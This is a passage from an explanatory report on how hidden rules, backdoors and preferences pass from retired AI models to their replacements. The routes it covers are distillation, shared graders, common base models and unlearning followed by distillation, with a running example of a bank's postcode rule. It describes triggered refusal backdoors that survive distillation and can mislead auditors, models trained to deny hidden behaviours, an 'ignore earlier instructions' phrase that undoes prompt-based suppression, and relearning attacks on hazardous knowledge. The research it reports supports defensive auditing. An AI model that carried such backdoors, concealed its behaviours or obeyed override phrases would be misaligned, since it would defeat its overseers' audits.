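When the trigger came at the end, the Llama and Gemma students barely needed a teacher. All three distilled Llama students had a selectivity of about 0.91, although their teachers' selectivity ranged from 0.09 to 0.61, so they seem to have learned the condition from the examples. An organisation that deleted the Llama teacher but kept those 150 examples would still have a dataset that teaches the rule. When the trigger's position varied, the teacher mattered more, especially for Gemma. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a trigger in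 a fixed position gives a consistent signal, while one in 150 different contexts is harder to learn without help.

The Qwen student, the smallest of the three at half a billion weights, needed the teacher even when the trigger was at the end. To find out what the teacher supplied, the researchers trained another version on the teacher's text without its logits. On prompts ending in "tq", the no-teacher version refused about 10% of the time, the text-only version 62%, and the fully distilled version 95%. The no-teacher and text-only students had seen identical refusals on the triggered prompts, so the difference between those two must come from the answers to the ordinary prompts.

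Those ordinary answers may not have contained any trace of the rule. Sumit and colleagues think text from its own model family is easier for a student to imitate than human writing, which may leave it more capacity to learn the few unusual examples. If so, "inherited" would be a misleading word. They propose rewriting the human answers in the teacher's style to test this, but haven't done so.

The number of triggered prompts also mattered. With the trigger at the end position, Qwen students learned the rule from 150 triggered prompts but not from 60. Doubling the number to 300 barely changed the result. The share needed may be lower with other methods. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) found that students could inherit a triggered behaviour when only 0.5% of the prompts contained the trigger and nobody supplied the target answers.

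With no triggered prompts, selectivity stayed within 0.004 of zero in every family, even though the students still learned from logits. This appears to contradict the 41.5% that Mansurov and colleagues found for "BadMagic", but the two groups counted refusals differently. Sumit and colleagues counted only answers that began with the teacher's exact refusal, and by a similarly strict measure Mansurov and colleagues' students also scored zero. Scoring Sumit and colleagues' students with a judge model would show how much of the disagreement remains. The groups also used different triggers and models, and every student in Sumit and colleagues' main experiments had different starting weights from its teacher.

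### How the condition changes in the copy

Even when a refusal rule reaches the student, the student may apply it to different inputs. Sumit and colleagues found three kinds of change:

- **A broader rule.** Gemma students of teachers with a randomly placed trigger still refused 79% of prompts with "tq", but their refusals with the control strings rose from the teachers' 14% to 26%.
- **A narrower rule.** Llama teachers with the trigger at the end also refused 71% of prompts ending in a control string. For their students, this fell to 6%, while refusals with "tq" stayed at 97%.
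- **A different position.** Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end also responded to it in the middle of an instruction, with refusal rates of 44%, 84% and 89%. Their students refused only 10–14% of prompts with the trigger in the middle, but about 85–88% with it at the end.

The change of position could mislead auditors. An auditor who knew that a retired Gemma teacher refused when "tq" appeared mid-sentence, and tested its successor the same way, would find few refusals and might approve it. The successor would still refuse almost every time the string came last. The no-teacher students had the same restriction, so it came from the training examples, not the teacher.

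When a trigger has a meaning, the student's refusals can also spread to sentences with other meanings. In an extra experiment, the trigger was a sentence asking the model to keep the current regulatory climate in mind. When the prompt instead ended with a request about the answer, such as to explain it clearly, the Qwen teachers refused about 7% of the time on average, while their students refused about 27% of the time.

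The bank's postcode rule could change in similar ways. A broader copy might also decline applications from neighbouring postcodes, much as students learned related traits from number sequences. A narrower copy might decline only flats in the original postcode, and an investigator who looked only for the exact old rule might then miss it because the average effect was too small. Paired test applications should therefore vary other details as well as the postcode. Sumit and colleagues' experiments involve one string, one sentence and one refusal, so they can't show whether a real rule would become broader or narrower.

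### What a null result can show

Amram tested a hidden intention that had no specific trigger word. The teacher, an Olmo 3 model, had a system prompt telling it that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to do so, and should therefore be helpful, harmless and honest. It answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after receiving too much change from a cashier. Filters removed any answer that looked harmful or odd. Amram then fine-tuned copies of the same model on the remaining answers, without the system prompt.

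To see whether the students had become harmful, Amram used 12 prompts in which doing harm would be easy. In one, a user promises to follow any advice without checking it and asks what to do with $20,000 in savings. The students of the secretly harmful teacher were no more harmful than control students.

This result provides almost no evidence about whether a harmful intention can pass to a student, because the teacher didn't show one on these prompts either. A judge model rated 7 of the teacher's 120 answers (5.8%) as harmful, the same rate as for the model with no secret prompt. Even a perfect copy of the teacher would have passed the test. The sample was also small, so the teacher's result is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 12%.

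The training procedure may have been unable to pass on preferences in the first place. Amram also trained students on number sequences from an owl-loving teacher, and these students named owls as their favourite animal only 0–2% of the time. Each student came from a single training run.

The refusal rule's failure to pass through sampled text is much better evidence. Mansurov and colleagues' teachers refused almost every triggered prompt on the same test the students later took, and exam knowledge did pass to students through the same kind of text. A null result is informative when the teacher clearly shows the behaviour on the test and the method is known to transmit something else. Even then, it applies only to the amount of data the researchers used, as the millions of number sequences in *Beyond Owls* show.

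Amram's students did pick up a detectable trace of their secretly harmful teacher. Amram used the method described earlier, in which a base model judges how well an answer fits each of several descriptions of the assistant. The method ranked batches of 30 answers from these students above batches from control students 94% of the time. At best, chat models asked to identify the source did little better than guessing. The trace could be a faint disposition to harm or just a habit of phrasing caused by the secret prompt. To find out which, Amram would need to use a teacher that does cause harm when it gets the chance, and then give its students the same chance.

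## Graders and other components shared between models

A model can pick up a hidden preference from a grader without seeing anything the grader wrote. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small language models (the students) write lists of invented words or numbers. A grader model with a favourite animal gave each list a single score, and each student trained only on its own lists and those scores. In 18 of 46 experiments, the student moved measurably towards the grader's favourite, compared with a twin whose grader preferred a different animal.

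A student given one number per list gets much less information than in on-policy distillation, where the teacher rates every token. An earlier experiment, *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), also had a biased judge assess a neutral student's number sequences, but first subtracted a neutral judge's scores, which left little except the bias. Kim and Choi used the judge's full score, and the preference accounted for only about 0.4–4% of the judge's total effect on the student.

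### How GRPO turns scores into training

The training method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the kind of RL that DeepSeek used for R1. One step works like this:

1. The student writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. The judge scores each answer. Here, the score was the log probability that the judge itself would give to the list.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the answer's advantage.
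4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the advantage. A penalty keeps the student close to its starting point.

Suppose a student writes four lists, and a judge that loves elephants scores them −43, −49, −51 and −57. The average is −50 and the standard deviation is 5, so the advantages are 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. A judge that loves tigers gives the same scores but swaps the middle two.

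| List | Elephant judge's advantage | Tiger judge's advantage | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 4 | −1.4 | −1.4 | 0.2 |

The last column connects the lists to the animals. The same weights determine which lists the student writes and which animal it prefers, so making a list more probable also changes the preference slightly. The number *k* measures this change. It also measures the reverse, which is how much more probable the list would become if the student's weights moved towards preferring elephants. For a small first step,

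Δ*B* ≈ *η* Σ *A*(*c*) *k*(*c*)

*B* is the student's preference, measured as the log probability of "elephant" minus that of "tiger", averaged over 40 questions. *A*(*c*) is the advantage of list *c*, and *η* is the learning rate. Because the advantages in a group average zero, the sum equals the number of lists times the covariance between *A* and *k*. The student therefore moves towards elephants if higher-scoring lists tend to have a higher *k*.

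In the example, the elephant judge's student moves by 0.26*η* and the tiger judge's student by 0.02*η*. Both move towards elephants, for reasons unrelated to the judges' preferences. Kim and Choi define transfer as half the difference, here 0.12*η*. If lists 2 and 3 swapped their values of *k*, transfer would be −0.12*η*, and the elephant judge would push its student towards tigers relative to the twin, the opposite of the judge's own preference.

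### How much of the preference arrives

The effects were small. In the 18 successful experiments, the ratio of the probabilities of the two animals' names differed between the twins by a factor of about 1.02 to 1.18. The students' sampled answers hardly changed. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 of the experiments and found a shift in two, which is weak evidence of a real change given the number of tests.

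To check that the judges' preferences caused the transfer, they had both judges score every list and trained the twins only on the part of the score that the judges had in common. The students changed about as much overall as before, but transfer disappeared in both experiments that included this check, falling from 0.089 to 0.004 in one and from 0.073 to −0.034 in the other. Twins with identical rewards should average zero, so the −0.034 suggests how noisy an average over eight pairs of students is. Doubling the difference between the judges' scores did not reliably increase transfer.

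The preference affected the scores in mundane ways. Judges scoring lists of invented words favoured those that shared letters with their animal's name. When the lists contained numbers, each animal prompt biased the judge slightly towards larger or smaller ones. Much of this number bias remained when the judge was told that it hated the animal, so it seems to come mostly from the presence of the animal's name in the prompt.

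In the main experiments, each judge was a copy of the student's own base model. The effect was not detectable when a Qwen model judged the Llama student or a Llama model judged the Qwen student. Larger judges, with 8 billion weights, also did not pass on a preference, even when they came from the student's own family. The scores of these judges still reflected their favourite animal, but they gave high scores to different lists, which did not shift the student's preference. These tests used fewer pairs of students than the successful experiments, so they may have missed a weak effect.

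How a judge acquires its preference can also affect whether the preference transfers. Kim and Choi fine-tuned some judges on comparisons that always named both animals in the same words and differed only in which animal was chosen. These judges expressed the preference when asked about animals, but it affected their scores for the lists much less, and it did not transfer to the Llama student in any of the three experiments of this kind. Asking a grader about its preferences is therefore a poor way to predict what a student model will learn from it.

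They also tested judges that favoured harsh, rude or persuasive answers. Six of 12 experiments showed a clear effect at the end of training, but in two of these the student moved away from what the judge favoured. The strongest effect came from a judge that favoured harshness, which changed how the Qwen student described its own manner. Across all 12 experiments, the choices implied by the students' probabilities changed by at most one percentage point.

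Kim and Choi present this as a risk in the most common form of RL on language models. That goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because many graders give an answer a mark, say out of ten, rather than reporting the probability they assign to each word. Such marks would often tie, which would hide small preferences. Replacing the scores with the lists' rank order did not noticeably weaken the effect, so the judge doesn't need to give exact scores, but it does have to rank the answers.

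### Replacing the student but keeping the grader

If a company retires a model and trains its replacement with the same grader, one source of the old policy remains. Kim and Choi's experiments come close to this situation because every run started with a fresh student, so deleting one student would not have affected the next. In one experiment, they trained 16 pairs of Qwen students using judges that preferred either warblers or slugs. In all 16 pairs, the student trained with the warbler judge ended up with a relatively stronger preference for warblers.

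The risk from a hidden preference seems greatest when the grader and the new student come from the same model. This happens naturally when a model grades its own answers, as DeepSeek-V4 did for some tasks. Choosing a student from another family would probably block most transfer of hidden preferences. It would not block a preference that is visible in the answers, such as the one for playful prose in OpenAI's Nerdy reward, because a playful answer would score well whichever model wrote it.

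The bank could make the same mistake. If the grader for its new loan screener marks down approvals for the old postcode, the new screener will learn to decline those applicants, even if the bank has deleted everything the old screener left behind.

### When the same people are rejected everywhere

Organisations that make decisions about people also share components. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied algorithmic monoculture, in which many employers or lenders rely on the same algorithm. They showed that it can make the group's decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what any one member would otherwise use. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to systems that share only some of their parts, such as training data or a base model. Their component-sharing hypothesis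 is that such systems will tend to fail the same people.

To test it, they divide the share of people whom every system rejects by the share expected if the systems decided independently. For two systems,

*H* = *P*(both reject) / [*P*(first rejects) × *P*(second rejects)]

Suppose two screeners each reject 20% of applicants. If their decisions were independent, 4% of applicants (0.2 × 0.2) would be rejected by both. If the actual figure is 15%, that is 3.75 times the rate expected under independence. Out of 1,000 applicants, both screeners reject 150 instead of 40. Replacing one screener with an independent one that also rejects 20% would reduce that number to about 40, but a replacement built from the same components might leave it near 150.

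The ratio is hard to compare between systems with different rejection rates. If two screeners each reject 20% of people, the ratio can't exceed 5, which it reaches when they reject exactly the same people. If each rejects 60%, the maximum is 1.67.

The experiments in *Picking on the Same Person* counted wrong predictions instead of rejections. The researchers trained models to predict different things about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. The models either all trained on the same sample of people or each trained on its own sample from the same population. Using the same sample generally raised the ratio, but the models' error rates were nearly identical in both conditions, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the difference. The effect was much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, where the ratio stayed near 1, so an audit that compares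 only groups might not detect it.

Sharing a base model had less consistent effects. With photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than models built on CLIP, a widely used image model. The hypothesis predicts the opposite. The researchers suspect that the models trained from scratch all learned the quirks of one small dataset, in which case shared data would again be the cause.

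#### Evidence from real applicants

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for the same pattern in 4.2 million real job applications screened by pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games and recommends some of them to the employer. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so four independent decisions would reject only about 3% of people every time. The observed share is roughly 3.3 times that. This ratio is approximate because some positions were stricter than others, but when the researchers allowed for each position's rejection rate, the number of people rejected everywhere was still well above what independence predicts. Of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4%, or about 21, got no recommendation.

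Some of the excess arose because 42 of the models served more than one employer, but few people applied to two employers with the same model. Most of it came from separate models that used the same measurements. Pymetrics let people play the games only once every 330 days and reused the results, so one bad day could affect an applicant's chances with every employer that used them for almost a year.

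For comparison, the researchers used an experiment by the economist Patrick Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Most of these companies were unlikely to share a vendor, and the share of applicants whom they all ignored was almost exactly what would be expected if the companies decided independently. The researchers take this as a sign that the excess may be specific to centralised algorithmic screening. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Kline's team deliberately made the invented applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ways that lead even unconnected employers to reject the same people, and the pymetrics data has no independent measure of who was suited to the jobs.

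A ratio above 1 can therefore arise without any shared component. Suppose 400 of 1,500 applicants lack a required qualification, and two screeners each reject 75% of those 400, independently of each other, and nobody else. Each then rejects 300 applicants (20%), and both reject 225 (15%), so the ratio is again 3.75. Among the 400 unqualified applicants alone, it is exactly 1. Calculating the ratio within groups can help an auditor find out what two systems are reacting to, but it doesn't show whether they have good grounds for rejecting people. The numbers would be the same if the 400 were fully qualified but lived in a postcode that both screeners penalised.

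#### Whether more people lose out

Another objection is that a shared algorithm may not leave more people without work. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) considers employers who each hire the best-ranked candidate still available. If there are 90 jobs for 100 people, ten will be left without one whether the employers use one ranking or many, though sharing a ranking changes which ten.

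This argument works well for jobs, where an employer who loses a candidate moves on to the next. It works less well for loans, since a bank can decline everyone below a certain score. And when the concern is a hidden rule, it matters most who loses out. If the shared ranking puts everyone from one postcode at the bottom, the same ten people will be out of work every time, and retiring the ranking at one employer will help them only there.

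### Errors that language models share

Companies that want independent decisions might choose language models from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different such models are by measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. In a set of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guessing.

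In the larger set, the rate was about 7 points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. But more accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

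They also had 20 models rate real résumés for real job descriptions, and simulated employers who each interviewed the quarter of applicants their model rated highest. If 20 employers all used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interview. If each used a different model, around 20% would get none, compared with 0.3% if each employer chose independently at random. Some of the applicants left out may have been poor candidates for all of the jobs.

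In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the multiple-choice data and reached a more cautious conclusion. Some questions are hard for every model, and any model is likely to choose certain wrong answers. When they allowed for this, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. The models may be fairly independent after all, or they may be so alike that their shared mistakes make the questions look hard.

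To test whether the second explanation was possible, Jo and colleagues trained a group of very similar models to predict people's incomes. These models seemed unrelated when analysed on their own, and the correlation appeared only after the researchers added different kinds of model. They also prove that any pattern of agreement has some set of hidden characteristics that can account for it. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance which reasons for agreement to allow for, and needs some clearly different systems for comparison.

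Shared errors also affect grading. Kim and colleagues used some of the models to mark the others' answers. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself, so the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. If a developer used such a judge as the grader in RL, training would reward the student for making the judge's mistakes. Replacing the judge with another accurate model might not help much if both make the same mistakes.

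### Copying and common causes

Two systems can share a rule because one copied it from the other, or because both got it from a common source. If two banks both decline applicants from one postcode, the second bank may have trained its screener on the first bank's decisions, or both may have bought screeners from vendors that used the same file of old loan decisions. The ratio of joint rejections could be 3.75 in either case, and comparing the screeners' answers more closely would not show which explanation is right.

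The difference matters when one of the banks retires its screener. If the second bank copied the first, it can remove the rule by rebuilding its screener without the first bank's decisions, provided nothing else in its data teaches the same rule. That rebuild won't remove the rule if both screeners learned it from the old file. Dates can rule out some explanations, since a system can't have copied one that did not yet exist. Otherwise, testing an explanation requires a control built without the suspected source.

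Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. A reward model is a grader that developers build by training a language model to predict which of two answers people prefer. The researchers had each one score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and independence higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about love and relationships lower. In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the top answer was "Freedom" for the Llama version and "Love" for the Gemma version.

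The original Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference before any reward training. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both, using identical data and settings, and the difference appeared again. This is good evidence that two Llama-based graders can share a preference because both inherited it from Llama, without either copying the other.

More preference data narrowed the gap between the Llama and Gemma graders, but removing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons. Graders built on Qwen still differed from both after that much training. A company that replaces a biased grader with another built on the same base model may therefore get much of the old bias back, even if it has deleted the old grader and all its scores.

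## Distilling a model after unlearning

A replacement that starts from new random weights can't inherit a bias from an old base model, but it still has to learn from something, and the retired system is often the best teacher available. The bank might want its next loan screener to weigh income and debts exactly as the old one did, but without the postcode rule. Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned a particular thing, but most methods only hide what they are meant to remove. Distilling the model afterwards can remove much more, although distillation also spread unwanted behaviour in several of the earlier cases.

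### Suppression and absence

A model with a suppressed capability may give the same answers as a model that never had it, even though its weights still support the capability. To tell them apart, researchers train each model on examples of the capability and measure how quickly the model learns it. They call this a relearning attack.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used such attacks to show how different two models with the same outputs can be. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's next-token probabilities on text in both languages, until the two made nearly identical predictions. No unlearning method could do better if judged by outputs alone. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to match the oracle.

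The attack used up to 8 million tokens of Korean. For each model the researchers tried ten learning rates and reported the most damaging result at every stage. The formerly bilingual model recovered its Korean quickly, while the randomly initialised one learned it slowly, at about the same rate as the oracle. Both students had copied the same teacher, so the difference came from their starting weights. The result was similar for arithmetic, where the researchers wanted to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

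An instruction is an even weaker form of suppression. In *DUET* (2026), a model scored 40.0 on questions about Harry Potter, and 4.5 when a prompt told it to withhold such knowledge. When the user told it to ignore earlier instructions, the score went back up to 37.6. OpenAI also relied on an instruction to stop Codex from mentioning goblins. A student distilled from the prompted model scored 6.0, and telling it to ignore earlier instructions raised that only to 7.3. This is encouraging, but a model can resist a prompt much more easily than it can resist retraining.

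### From an unlearned teacher to a fresh student

Anyone who already had an oracle would use it, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning. One of their three methods, MaxEnt, trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all next tokens on unwanted text while keeping its predictions on other text. In 100 training steps, the average loss on Korean (−ln of the probability given to the actual next token) rose from 3.47 to 12.38, while the loss on English barely changed. Giving every token in the vocabulary of about 256,000 the same probability would produce a loss of about 12.45, so the model was guessing almost at random on Korean. In arithmetic, ten steps cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.8% to 1.3%, and on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%.

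These models relearned quickly when attacked. The researchers then distilled each one into a student with random starting weights, using the teacher's logits on both wanted and unwanted material. The student read Korean text, but it was trained to match the teacher's nearly flat distribution at each position instead of predicting the next word, so there was little Korean to learn. In a LessWrong post, also called *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the researchers compare this to an algebra teacher who pretends not to know algebra, so the students learn none.

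The distilled students resisted relearning better than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. The weakest results came from RMU, a method that disrupts a model's internal activations on unwanted material. In arithmetic, at the lowest learning rate the researchers list, RMU left the model with 22.8% accuracy on multiplication and division but had already reduced its accuracy on addition and subtraction to 75.8%. The RMU teacher's students relearned quickly, presumably because its outputs still contained enough multiplication for them to copy.

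### Damaging the weights instead of replacing them

Training a student from random weights took about as much computation as pretraining did in these experiments. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version called UNDO, for "Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs":

1. Suppress the capability with an ordinary unlearning method, which gives weights *θ*<sub>u</sub>.
2. Make a damaged copy with weights *θ*′ = (1 − *α*)*θ*<sub>u</sub> + *αβN*. Here *N* is a set of random weights like those of an untrained model, *α* (between 0 and 1) controls how much of the old weights to remove, and *β* controls the size of the noise.
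3. Distil the unlearned model into the damaged copy until the copy recovers 95% of its teacher's performance on the wanted tasks, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

With *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a random value of 0.20 give a new weight of 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.212. Almost all the damage here comes from shrinking the old weight, which fits the researchers' finding that *α* affected robustness much more than *β* did.

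They measured robustness as

*R* = (*P*<sub>UNDO</sub> − *P*<sub>unlearned</sub>) / (*P*<sub>filtered</sub> − *P*<sub>unlearned</sub>)

where *P* is performance on the unwanted task after the attack. If the merely unlearned model recovers to 90%, the filtered one reaches 50% and the UNDO model 70%, *R* is 0.5. A score of 1 doesn't mean that the capability can't return. In arithmetic, even the oracle reached 50% under attack, since anyone can teach a model to multiply.

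More damage made the model more robust but took more computation to repair. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and even *α* = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, meaningful improvements began at about *α* = 0.55. With *α* = 0.6, distillation used around 35% as much data as pretraining for language and 20% for arithmetic. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computation. Two earlier methods designed to resist retraining lost much of their advantage after 500 retraining steps.

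In the discussion under the post, the researcher Fabien Roger called UNDO "brutally expensive", because reaching half the robustness of filtering took around 30% of the computation needed to train from scratch. The researchers behind UNDO replied that companies already distil large models into smaller ones to save running costs, and could add unlearning beforehand for little extra. That is a good answer for a company that was planning to distil anyway, but it doesn't help one that wants to repair a system already in use. The researchers also pointed out that UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Roger replied that a developer could train a classifier on the same few labels and use it to filter the rest.

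#### Hazardous knowledge

The researchers then tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, using the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone misuse biology or attack computer systems. UNDO made the model more resistant to relearning in both areas, whether they had first used MaxEnt or RMU. But the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, fell from 55% to 49% with *α* = 0.25, to 37% with *α* = 0.35, and to 25%, the level of guessing, with *α* = 0.6.

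UNDO's trade-off between robustness and lost knowledge was about as good here as that of the other methods, so its clear lead in the small experiments disappeared. The researchers attribute this to too little distillation, since they used only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of Gemma's original training data. This is plausible given how much data the smaller models needed, but only a much longer run could confirm it. They also had no Gemma model retrained on filtered data for comparison. The evidence that UNDO can match filtering therefore comes from small models and from two subjects, Korean and multiplication, that are unusually easy to separate from everything else.

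### Why distillation removes some things and passes on others

In a later essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the first author, Bruce Lee, connects these results with subliminal learning. A fresh student learns only from the teacher's outputs, and hidden traits pass mainly between models that share starting weights. Together with the earlier cases, this suggests that three factors affect what a student receives.

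| Factor | Makes removal more likely | Makes transfer more likely |
|---|---|---|
| What the teacher's outputs express | Nearly uniform predictions on Korean text | Answers that still carry a disposition, as Gemma's carried distress |
| The student's starting weights | New random weights | The teacher's own base model, as with animal preferences in number sequences |
| What the student trains on | Sampled text, which usually missed the planted refusal rule | Logits, which passed the refusal rule on much more often |

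Lee and colleagues trained their students on logits, but this did little harm because unlearning had already flattened the teacher's logits for Korean. Logits are a bigger problem when the developer filters the data but leaves the teacher unchanged. The researchers give the example of a company that wants to remove the location of one data centre. It deletes every sentence that mentions the location but keeps a harmless sentence about another data centre. Where that sentence names a place, the teacher gives a high probability to both locations, so the student learns both.

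Researchers had a similar result when they tried to remove a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees. When they deleted the tree stories before distillation, the student still did well on them. When they made the teacher unlearn the ability first, the student relearned it quickly. Stories with and without trees have much the same contexts, whereas Korean and English text have almost nothing in common. The bank's postcode rule seems more like the tree case, since a screener's probabilities for applicants in neighbouring postcodes might reveal a good deal about how it treats applicants in the penalised one.

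Other experiments had mixed results on whether logits pass on memorised facts. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), students trained on a teacher's probabilities for some memorised examples also learned something about others they had never seen. But *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) examined 1,955 passages that a teacher had memorised and an ordinarily trained comparison model had not, and found that the distilled student had memorised only 18 of them (0.9%). In earlier research on translation models, students trained on the teacher's written output usually inherited what the teacher had memorised. This may be because a teacher that recites a memorised sentence puts the whole sentence in the training data.

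Lee also hopes that distilling a deceptive model into a fresh student would produce an honest model, because the student would learn what the teacher pretends to be. This may work for a trait the teacher never expresses. It is less likely to work for a disposition that affects ordinary answers, since Tang and Yen's student models learned to accept harm after training on correct science answers written by a model of another family.

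*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) uses distillation to expose hidden behaviours rather than remove them. Its teacher models had been trained to deny their hidden behaviours. When the researchers distilled each teacher into its own base model, the students admitted the behaviours significantly more often. Knowledge of the behaviour seems to have passed more easily than the tendency to conceal it. The increase in admissions largely disappeared when the student had a different base model. The student should therefore start from the teacher's base model if the aim is to expose a hidden rule, and from fresh weights if the aim is to remove it.

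UNDO falls between these. In the Gemma experiment, *β* was zero, so the researchers added no noise and the student started with the teacher's weights reduced by a quarter. This was enough to slow relearning, but it is far from a new initialisation, so a hidden preference that depends on shared weights might still pass. Lee and colleagues tested only relearning attacks, so their results don't show whether it would.

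### When nobody has identified the rule

Lee and colleagues knew exactly what they wanted to remove. If the bank has never noticed the postcode rule, it has no reason to suppress it, and the old screener will pass the rule on to its replacement. Some alternatives require even more foresight. For the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a developer has to choose the unwanted subject before training starts. Training then confines knowledge of that subject to particular weights, so that the developer can delete those weights later.

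Sometimes a company can identify the suspect data without knowing what a model learned from it. The bank might distrust one loan officer's decisions, for example, without knowing what rule that officer followed. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (Luong and Chen, 2026) describes a method for such cases, provided the company still has the weights from before fine-tuning and the rest of the data. Suppose the good data moved one weight by 3 and the suspect data moved another by 4. Shrinking both changes by half gives 1.5 and 2. A little retraining on the good data restores the first to 3 but leaves the second at 2. The second change has fallen from 4 to 2, and doubling that reduction brings it to 0, which gives an estimate of the model that would have resulted without the suspect data. In practice, the method extrapolates the changes in the model's predictions rather than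 its weights, distils the result into the model, and repeats the process several times.

This gives unlearning a stopping point, which most suppression methods lack. GradDiff, one of Lee and colleagues' other methods, pushed the loss on Korean to about 35, far above the 12.45 of blind guessing. That model was confidently wrong about Korean, which is different from never having learned it. When Luong and Chen tested their method on facts about invented authors, its results were on average 3.7 times closer to a retrained model's than the next-best method's were. Real fine-tuning is messier than the example, and the good data may teach the same rule again.

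Egan and colleagues searched several students' weights for a shared direction, which doesn't require naming the trait or the suspect data. But they gave the teacher the same system prompt in every task, which probably made the trait unusually consistent.

Removing a rule can also leave a model without a skill it would have learned if retrained. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) proves, for a simple model, that retraining without even a tiny part of the data can produce a feature the original never had. If the old screener used the postcode as a shortcut, a screener trained without the biased decisions might have learned to judge how stable each applicant's income is. Suppressing the postcode rule doesn't teach the old screener that skill, so a student distilled from it can't copy the skill.

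### What relearning speed measures

Retraining is a demanding test of unlearning. *RepSelect* (2026) compared several attacks on unlearned models, including rounding off their weights, and none recovered more knowledge than fine-tuning on data related to the removed subject. But a model that relearns the subject slowly may still retain some knowledge of it.

Roger had suggested in the same discussion that developers could train against unwanted text during pretraining. Another commenter recalled, without a reference to hand, that this had been found to damage general ability. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried it with medical knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the pretraining data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then counted how many tokens of medical research it took to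 bring each model up to the level of one trained on everything. At about a billion weights, the results were:

| Model | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtered data only | 0.10 million |
| Filtered data, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtered data with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

General ability declined little. The suppressed model needed about 20 times as much retraining as one that had never been trained on the removed documents. A model can therefore resist relearning for reasons other than lacking the knowledge, and it can be more resistant than a filtered model. But even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, so a determined attacker could easily train on that many.

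Slow relearning can also be a sign of general collapse, as *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) warns, so MMLU scores matter a lot in the Gemma experiment. The opposite error is to conclude that a behaviour has returned when it hasn't. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) points out that a recovered detector must distinguish inputs that have the feature from inputs that don't. If retraining makes the bank's screener decline more people everywhere, the postcode rule hasn't returned.

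Lee suspects that no low-compute method can remove a capability in a way that survives retraining. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) is a possible counterexample. Its method doesn't train a new student model, yet after further training on material other than the removed facts, accuracy on those facts was only 3%, compared with 23% for RMU. In a stronger test, the researchers retaught the model up to half of 20 removed answers, and it recovered at most one of the others. Isolated facts may be easier to remove than a broad skill like reading Korean, and a single postcode rule might be easier still, though none of these experiments tried to remove a decision rule.

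The choice of retraining data also matters. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that relearning attacks were strong when they included the removed examples, and that indirect substitutes recovered far less. This is a problem for a company that cleans its model but keeps its old records. If the bank distils a screener without the postcode rule and later updates it on the old decision log, the update will be a relearning attack.

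## Deletion orders and the retirement of models

A regulator can order a company to delete both its old records and the models it trained on them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and privacy rules, has done this since 2019. Lawyers call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement. It aims to stop companies from keeping what they gained by misusing people's data. The orders therefore cover models based on the data used to train them, regardless of how the models behave.

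### How the orders define the models

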